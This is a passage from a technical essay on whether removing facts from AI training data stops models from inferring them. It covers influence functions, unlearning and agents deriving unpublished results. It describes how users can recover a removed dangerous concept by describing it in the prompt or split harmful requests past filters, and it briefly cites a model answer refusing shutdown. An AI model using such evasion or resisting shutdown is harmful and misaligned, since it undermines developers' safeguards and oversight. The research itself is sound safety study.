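| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

These statistics describe how well each explanation fits the data. Leaving them out made little difference, so their absence did not cause the model's failure. The researchers conclude that in these cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations.

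The results on the invented cases don't fit this conclusion well. The model could not have read the history of these cases, yet it got 83% of them right with the names in place and 25% without. Descriptions full of neutral symbols are harder for any reader to follow because they lack the meaning that ordinary words carry, which probably explains part of the drop from 87% to 48%.

Relativity is also the one case the disguise did not affect. The researchers attribute this to the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which anyone who knows the theory will recognize even with different letters. Without relativity, the score on the renamed cases falls to about 35% (17 of 48 attempts), which could still be due to chance. So a disguise can cause a modern model to fail, or it can leave the theory recognizable and let the model pass. Training on old text avoids both problems but produces a much weaker model.

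### How much a failure counts

No result so far shows a date-limited model inferring a major discovery from its training data. This is weak evidence about what the strongest models could do, because old text makes poor training material. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, scanning software turned "everything" into "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

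The subject matter of old books also differs from that of modern tests. Levine and colleagues trained a control model with the same design as talkie, but on modern web text. Talkie did about as well as the control on basic language and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the overall gap roughly in half.

When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Someone who tests a date-limited model on physics in modern English may therefore underestimate its ability.

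The supply of old text also limits how far these models can grow. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The 2026 models that work out answers nobody has published are far more capable.

Larger date-limited models will be better at inferring missing facts, but they will also learn more from any later text that leaks into their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that small models learn slowly even from repeated statements of a fact, so they would probably learn nothing from one misdated journal. A much larger model might learn general relativity from it, and its developers could then mistake the result for a rediscovery. Researchers could estimate this risk with controls like Liu's, by deliberately adding a few later documents to the training data of copies of the model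 and measuring how many are needed before the copies reproduce the discovery.

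## Working out unpublished answers by reasoning at length

A data-exclusion proof covers only the training that produced a model's weights. After training, the model can spend hours on a question, run programs, search the web, make thousands of attempts and take hints from a user, so it may work out an excluded fact that it couldn't state when first asked.

In out-of-context reasoning, the model writes no steps, so it must infer the fact either during training or in the forward pass that produces the answer. A model that reasons at length writes its steps down, so it needs only the premises and the ability to take each next step. The conclusion need not be in the weights, so an inspector who examined them beforehand might not find it. But the inspector can read which premises the model wrote down, unless the developer hides the steps.

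A model that writes out its steps also doesn't need copies of the same fact in both its early and late layers. Once it has written that Russ's spouse is Hay, "Hay" is part of its input, and its early layers can look up where Hay was born. The number of layers therefore no longer limits the number of steps.

Repeated attempts help too. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

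1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q = 1%) and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it every time. The user also needs a way to recognize the right answer among the 300, such as trying each code in a lock or running a program that checks proofs.

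Let E now include the prompt and everything else the model receives after training, such as documents or measurements its tools return. Longer reasoning can bring a model's answer closer to the probability an ideal reader would assign, P(F | D, E), but only new information in E can change that probability.

### Physics calculations that nobody had published

Researchers can test this kind of derivation without access to a model's training data by using problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Some came from the specialists' unpublished research notes. More often, the specialists changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

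One problem is to find the Page time of a black string, a kind of stretched-out black hole. The Page time is when the entropy of the black string's radiation stops growing. An earlier paper studied a similar system in five-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find or recall the paper's equations, adapt them to four dimensions, and write a program to solve them, taking care at the endpoints, where the equations become singular. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

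Chandra and colleagues wanted each problem to have a single answer that a program could check. A formula can take many equivalent forms, so they asked for numbers instead. In a problem about axions, hypothetical particles that can turn into light inside a solid, they added values for the axion's mass and speed, the solid's refractive index and other quantities. Some of the values in such problems were irrelevant, so a model could not tell from the list which ones the formula needed.

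Five agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools, each attempted the full set once with web search and once without. All five could run programs.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
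| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, Astra produced about 18,000 tokens per problem and cost about $2.33 per problem. DeepSeek produced about 460,000 tokens per problem and solved far fewer problems, so writing more does not by itself lead to the right answer.

The results without web search are more relevant to exclusion, because the agents had to rely mostly on what they had learned in training. Small differences between the two columns could be chance. A human would have to look up the formulas and notation for many of the problems in particular papers, but the best agents did nearly as well without access to those papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. So even if a developer proved that no training document stated the answer to the black-string problem, a user could still get it for a few dollars by having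 a model apply the methods in its training data.

Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while solving their problems. But the grading provides some evidence against copying. In several cases, they first marked Astra's answer wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched Astra's. Astra could not have copied those answers from the original solutions.

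These scores depend on the problems being well defined. When the question and known physics together fix the answer, P(F | D, E) is close to 1 and the model only has to derive it. The one problem that no agent solved was less well defined. It gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, and its solution relied partly on an unusual reading of the prompt. Two other prompts did not specify every convention, so the grading had to accept more than one answer.

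The specialists had also chosen the questions. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to build a theory and decide what to calculate from it before doing a concrete calculation, and that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Someone trying to recover an excluded fact also has to find a suitable question. For example, it may not be possible to work out from public chemistry which catalyst a secret process uses. It is more likely to be possible to work out which of several given compounds would speed up the reaction most, though the company may have picked another compound because it was cheaper.

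A test of what models can derive goes out of date quickly. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the best models left most of their research-level problems unsolved. This is only a rough comparison because the two sets of problems differ. A model can also become more capable, with the same weights, when people improve its tools. Chandra and colleagues expect that even their weakest agents would do much better if a person checked their work and asked for corrections. A developer who tests a model on the day of its release may therefore underestimate what users will get from it a year later, even though the exclusion proof is still true.

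### Proofs and attacks that follow from definitions

Open problems in mathematics are an even stricter test, because no document can contain a proof that nobody has found. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that such a flow can break down in finite time, along with a formal version that a computer can check.

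It is a systematic fact that smooth flows can break down, because this follows from the equations and the ordinary rules of mathematics. An ideal reader of the textbooks would have been certain of it long before anyone proved it. Mathematicians had already discussed both possible answers in print, so a model could have guessed the right one without a proof. A developer who wanted to exclude the result would therefore have to choose whether to test documents for the claim or for the proof. A test for the claim would match decades of speculation, but no document would have contained the proof.

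Cryptographic weaknesses can follow from published definitions in the same way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, and finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for years without noticing the weakness, although everything needed to find it was public.

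A developer who excludes a message's original text from the training data but leaves in the encrypted version is relying on the encryption having no such weakness. A user's budget also affects what they can derive. The HAWK attack cost over 40,000 times as much as one of Astra's physics answers.

### Random-looking numbers that came from a clock

No amount of reasoning can reveal a randomly generated password unless other data depend on it. But people can mistake a systematic fact for an arbitrary one, as they did for more than 20 years with some numbers behind a widely used cryptographic standard.

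ECDSA, a standard for signing digital messages, relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted ECDSA in 2000, it published a 20-byte "seed" for each of a set of curves. A program hashes the seed to set one of the curve's parameters. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the most popular story, in which an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

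According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning this story. The model solved it in under 30 minutes. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he describes confirming the solution with a separate program.

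Whoever made the seeds had started an ordinary random number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock. The program took the generator's output 20 bytes at a time and tried each string until one gave a valid curve. For the curve P-256, the starting value was 871696354, the clock's value at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the 1,842nd string became the seed.

A string of 20 bytes has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, or about 10⁴⁸, far too many to search. But 1997 and 1998 together contain only 63,072,000 seconds. Valsorda generously allows for 16 usable candidates from each starting second, which gives about a billion possibilities, or 2³⁰. Once someone suspects the method, a computer can try every second in those years and compare the output with the published seeds.

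The missing fact was the origin of the seeds, which were public, so anyone could check a guess against them. In the opposite case, a developer removes a number from the training data because it looks arbitrary. If a program generated that number from the time of day, a user who knows or guesses the program can list the candidates, but still needs a way to test them, such as a stored hash of the number. The developer should find out how the number was generated before relying on deletion.

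The model may have read about the joke even though the prompt didn't mention it, since people had discussed it online for years. The recovered method also produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no rule that explains which ones the NSA left out. A bug in the original program may have caused the omissions. If somebody picked among the seeds, the choice may have been arbitrary, and no search through clock times would reveal the reason.

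### Facts that depend on new measurements

Some facts that aren't arbitrary still can't be derived from existing text because they depend on a measurement nobody has made. Before the 1919 eclipse, a physicist could calculate that the Sun should bend starlight by 0.87 arcseconds using a Newtonian argument, or by 1.75 using Einstein's theory. Further calculation could not show for certain which was right, so astronomers had to photograph the stars. Similarly, existing chemistry may suggest that two compounds are about equally likely to work as a drug, and an ideal reader would stay near 50% until somebody tested them.

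*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested how well models handle research they have not read about. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. An agent sees the paper's topic, proposes something to investigate, suggests an experiment and then receives the result that the paper reported. After several rounds it lists its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's. Cui tested five models released in 2025, and all except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs. Cui takes this as a sign that some of the models' apparent skill comes from memory.

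The drop is weaker evidence about derivation than it may seem, because the exercise itself supplied the new measurements. Part of the difficulty was guessing what the researchers had chosen to study, which a model trained on the paper would not need to do. The program accepted a proposal only if it was close enough in meaning to an item from the paper, so a sensible idea that the researchers never pursued counted as a miss. Cui also acknowledges that the sample is small, that developers don't fully disclose their training data, and that the cause of the drop needs further study.

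Another of Cui's tests concerns measurements more directly. The exercises sometimes returned a plausible but false result. When Cui showed the models each false result by itself and asked whether it was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so their knowledge of neuroscience was not enough to work out how the experiments had come out. Some results are easier to predict. In BrainBench, an earlier test that Cui cites, language models predicted neuroscience results better than human experts did.

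Stronger models will probably do better at both tasks, but only as far as the earlier literature favours one outcome over another. A developer who excludes a measurement should therefore ask whether experts who knew that literature would have predicted the result. If most of them would have, a model might too.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

An agent with access to a database can also use existing measurements that nobody has fully interpreted. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) described such a search. CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes, was itself first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

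Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered over 200,000 enzymes that write DNA from RNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines such an enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The agents could find this pattern because it was in DNA sequences that laboratories had already read, but finding out what the system does requires experiments. Laboratory tests have shown that the repeats produce short RNA molecules during an infection, but nobody knows what these are for.

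Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, has questioned whether the discovery was new. A Copenhagen expert said that the team had been sharing its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company suggested.

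Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Recul relays the company's account that people wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, while the agents decided for themselves which candidates looked interesting. The company did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Outside scientists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, thought the agents had used real judgment in pursuing a broad goal.

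A data-exclusion proof could settle one part of this, whether Mestre's text was in the training data. The proof would have to cover every stage of training for the model that the agents used. Mestre could give the drafts to a verifier, who would search the training record for any run of tokens that also appears in the drafts. If nothing matched, the model had not trained on the drafts in that wording, though it might have trained on a paraphrase. Searching for the DNA repeats would be less useful, because a match could come from public databases that contain the same sequences.

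The proof could not show how much the scientists' prompt gave away, whether the agents had access to other people's notes while they worked, or whether someone on the team already suspected the answer. Checking those things would require the prompts and the agents' logs. Establishing who noticed the pattern first would require dated drafts, and Recul notes that outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's evidence with Anthropic's. A clean certificate would also do little to rule out human guidance, the explanation Mestre finds most plausible. If the certificate were clean and the logs showed little guidance, the most likely explanation would be that two groups had found the same pattern in the same public sequences.

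### Explaining a removed concept in a prompt

A user can also supply the missing material. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing a concept from a model does not stop people from explaining it back. They write M for the original model, M̂ for the model after removal, and X̂ for questions about the removed concept. With a suitable prompt,

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

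so the altered model answers much as the original did. They stress that this applies even to exact unlearning, where the result is indistinguishable from a model that never trained on the concept. A perfect exclusion proof would therefore not prevent it.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes every document about tigers. If a user describes a big, striped cat, the model can still reason about the animal from what it has learned about cats and stripes. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, which would also remove some of what the model has learned about zebras.

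The paper contains no experiments, but results from O'Brien and colleagues support part of its argument. Their models, trained on data from which some biology had been removed, answered questions about that biology well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

How much this helps a user depends on what the user already knows. Someone who tells the model that City 50337 is Paris learns nothing by asking which city it is, but can now get the model's knowledge of Paris under the code name. A user who knows what a substance should do but not how to make it might gain much more. Shumailov and colleagues give an example in which the developer removes all text that names a dangerous device. A user describes the device by its properties, and the model works out the rest from ordinary chemistry. This is possible only if the remaining data determine the method and the model is good enough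 at chemistry to find it.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. They expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. A refusal can also reveal which information is dangerous, for example when a model declines to explain one recipe among many ordinary ones.

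## Tracing an inferred fact to the documents that implied it

Suppose a developer deletes every document that states which catalyst a secret process uses and proves that none remain, but the trained model still identifies the catalyst. Searching the training data again for the statement turns up nothing. The developer needs a method that traces the model's answer back to the documents that implied it, so that the next training run can leave them out.

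The obvious way to test whether a document contributed to an inferred answer is to delete it, retrain the model, and check whether the answer has become less likely. This requires a full training run for each document, and a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of deleting a document without retraining.

### How influence functions work

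Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on document z. In theory, training finds the weights with the lowest average loss over all N documents. Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to deleting z. For small ε, the best weights shift by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. To see what the shift does to an answer, let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Then

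influence of z on the answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive score means that more weight on z would make the answer more likely.

The curvature matters because changing the weights to fit one document can increase the loss on the others. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of a document's loss is equally large for both. If the average loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the document moves the second weight 100 times as far. A method that ignored H would treat the two shifts as equal.

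H has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so nobody can compute it in full. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices. This let them apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

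Real training also stops before it reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima. The scores therefore estimate only how the finished model would shift if it had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect the scores to miss large reorganizations during training. Grokking is one such reorganization, so the scores may overlook documents that first taught a model to combine facts.

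Computing the gradient of every training document still takes a lot of computation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining. They processed 80 questions together and searched a sample of 5 million documents.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many documents. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of a document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted, no document scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence.

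Larger models also drew on less obvious documents. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top documents merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top document was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks the crew to stay. A search for words from the answer would probably miss such a clue.

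### Stating a fact and affecting the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a complete pretraining set instead of a sample. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stores it for reuse. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

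For 5,415 facts, researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. They checked whether each method's top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
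|---|---|---|
| Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

Word search was better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model's answer. Some of these passages contained clues. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a page about a gaming podcast for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

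Once the passages that state a fact have been removed from the training data, a word search can't find them, so the developer has to look for documents that influenced the model's answer. But researchers have traditionally scored fact-tracing methods by how well they find passages that state the fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, criticizes earlier tests because the passages they count as correct often share words with the question. A method could do well on such tests and still miss a document that only implies the fact, such as a supplier's notice that never mentions the catalyst.

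### How accurate the methods are now

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods against actual retraining. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times, and measured how closely each method's scores matched the ranking of the real effects, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
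| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Only the final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Only the final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the entire training run to calculate how each document's weight affected the result. It needs intermediate states from training, which a developer can save but outsiders rarely have. Quirke and colleagues also used it on a 7-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly text on the biology that the original filter had removed. Deleting the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on questions about that biology by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for deleting tokens at random. But this text covered the subject directly, and the fine-tuning trained only a small add-on to the model, so the result is weak evidence that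 MAGIC could find scattered clues in a full pretraining run.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards and away from its own answer, then look for training documents on which its loss changes. They still call data attribution a "fundamental open problem". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does not claim to estimate causal influence at trillion-token scale.

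A test from November 2026 comes closer to exclusion. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text after removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common. On 3,221 facts, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model did not know 261 of the about 660 facts that the full model knew.

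Some of the surviving answers were not inferences. The questions were multiple choice, and removing "Warsaw" from the text also made the model less likely to choose it as a wrong answer to other questions, and so more likely to choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. The filter may also have missed some names.

The researchers knew which sentences had mattered for the 261 lost facts, because removing those sentences had removed the answer. Yet at most 26% of the ten top-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and with one method 66% mentioned only one. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) altered documents matched to particular questions and retrained models on them from a checkpoint. They also concluded that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model knows.

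### When many documents each contribute a little

Suppose a thousand equally useful clues together raise the probability of an answer from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The natural logarithm of the probability rises by about 6.9, so each clue accounts for about 0.007. Whether a search can find a clue that weak depends on how many unrelated documents score as high by mistake. If one in a thousand does, a search of Chang and colleagues' 365 million passages will return the thousand clues mixed with 365,000 unrelated passages.

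Deleting one document at a time can make even strong clues look useless. Each of the twenty clues to the catalyst doubled the odds of the right answer against its rivals, but removing one clue lowers the answer's probability only from 99.9% to 99.8%. A developer can partly avoid this by measuring the odds instead of the probability, since removing any one clue halves the odds.

Developers usually estimate the effect of a group of documents by adding up the documents' individual scores, but the sum can be too low or too high. If two documents each reveal the door code 481, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so their leave-one-out effects sum to zero even though deleting both would remove the code. If the code follows only from the two documents containing 305 and 786 together, deleting either one removes it, so the sum is twice the true effect of deleting both. Heo, Yun and colleagues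 (2026) add a term for how each pair of examples acts together in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. This predicted the effect of removing groups much better, but they checked it against retraining only on small models such as image classifiers. The pairwise term also misses cases where three or more clues work only in combination.

### What it costs to remove the clues

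The closest published test of finding clues and deleting them is a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how models with 67 million parameters learn 15 grammatical patterns, such as when to write "themselves" instead of "herself". For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text. One such clue, for a pattern involving more complicated sentences, was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves".

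Retraining without these clues lowered accuracy on the pattern by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without randomly chosen similar sentences. Accuracy on a pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own clues were removed, but only 0.3 points when another pattern's were. So influence functions can pick out useful indirect evidence, at least in a small model.

But the models usually kept much of their ability after the clues were deleted, and the largest losses tended to be on patterns they had barely learned. Because the direct examples stayed in the data, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn a pattern from clues alone, or whether deleting the clues would prevent that. Checking the deletions took 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

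Deleting a factual clue may do more harm, because the same document often teaches the model something else. Ruis and colleagues found that, for 55% of factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 documents that most influenced a 7-billion-parameter model. For mathematical reasoning questions, it almost never did. The model instead drew on documents that showed a method, such as code for calculating the slope of a line, and the same documents helped with other slope questions. A developer who traces how a model inferred a catalyst's identity might similarly find general explanations of how catalysts work. Deleting them would make the model worse at chemistry, and it might still be able to infer the fact from the remaining documents.

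Removing 366,000 passages, as in the calculation above, would delete only 0.1% of the 365 million. A developer could accept that loss for one fact, though it would probably fall mostly on related subjects. Doing the same for a thousand facts would delete about 63% of the data if the passages flagged for each fact were unrelated to those flagged for the others.

### Planting clues to test an exclusion claim

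A developer can measure how readily a model makes this kind of inference instead of trying to find every clue. The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment.

Researchers invent 40 sculptors and draw the metal of each one's last statue at random from a list of 50. Orla Venn's is nickel. No document mentions both Venn and nickel, but some contain clues. According to a museum label, the statue's metal is denser than zinc, and according to a foundry's notes, it melts at a lower temperature than iron. For each statue, the researchers choose ten clues that together rule out every metal on the list but one, so an ideal reader could name the metal from those ten. Further clues add only repetition and variety.

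The researchers then train four models with the same starting weights and settings. Each model's dataset has 1,000 planted passages about each statue, of which 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 are clues. The rest mention the statue but contain no information about its metal, so Venn appears equally often in all four datasets. The model trained without clues is the control. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) similarly uses a control dataset with random sentences removed but every mention of the people and things in the paper's questions kept.

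For each of ten more statues, all four datasets also include 1,000 passages that directly state its metal, to check that the models can learn a fact from that many passages. All 50 statues can go in one training run, since Bordt and Pawelczyk successfully ran several experiments together. They also found signs that text seen late in training has a stronger effect, so the planted passages should be spread evenly over the run.

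The researchers ask each model to name the metal, first immediately and then after a chain of thought. The prompt contains no clues, and the model has no search tools. Guessing would get about one of the 40 right.

| Immediate answer | With a chain of thought | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right with 10 clues | Right with 10 clues | A few scattered clues are enough, so deleting statements gives little protection |
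| Right only with 1,000 clues | Right with 10 clues | The model remembers a few clues but needs many before it can answer at once |
| Wrong even with 1,000 clues | Right | The model combines the clues only when it writes them out |
| Wrong | Wrong, but right about the stated metals | The model doesn't make this inference under these conditions |
| Wrong | Wrong, also about the stated metals | The model learned too little for the test to show anything |

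If the control model also does better than guessing, the questions reveal the answer or a statement of the fact has leaked into the data. The researchers should also ask all four models which of two metals is denser or melts first, because a model without this knowledge can't use the clues.

The researchers can also use the planted passages to test tracing methods. They know which passages are clues, so they can count how many a method ranks near the top. They can then delete the passages it flags, retrain the model, and ask it about both the statues and ordinary metallurgy. Comparing its answers with those of a model retrained after random deletions would show how much of any loss of knowledge came from removing the clues.

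Four pretraining runs are expensive. Continuing from a partly trained checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, costs much less, but it puts every clue late in training, which may exaggerate each clue's effect.

The test could make inference look easier than it is for a real secret. Every clue includes the sculptor's name, while the documents about a secret project may use several code names or none. The model also already has a concept of each of the 50 metals, but it may have no concept of a secret method. However, a larger model or one with better tools might succeed where the tested models fail.

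The hardest part for the developer is estimating how many clues to the real fact are in the data. The developer may find that the models start naming the metals at 100 clues, but still not know whether the training set holds ten clues to the catalyst or ten thousand.
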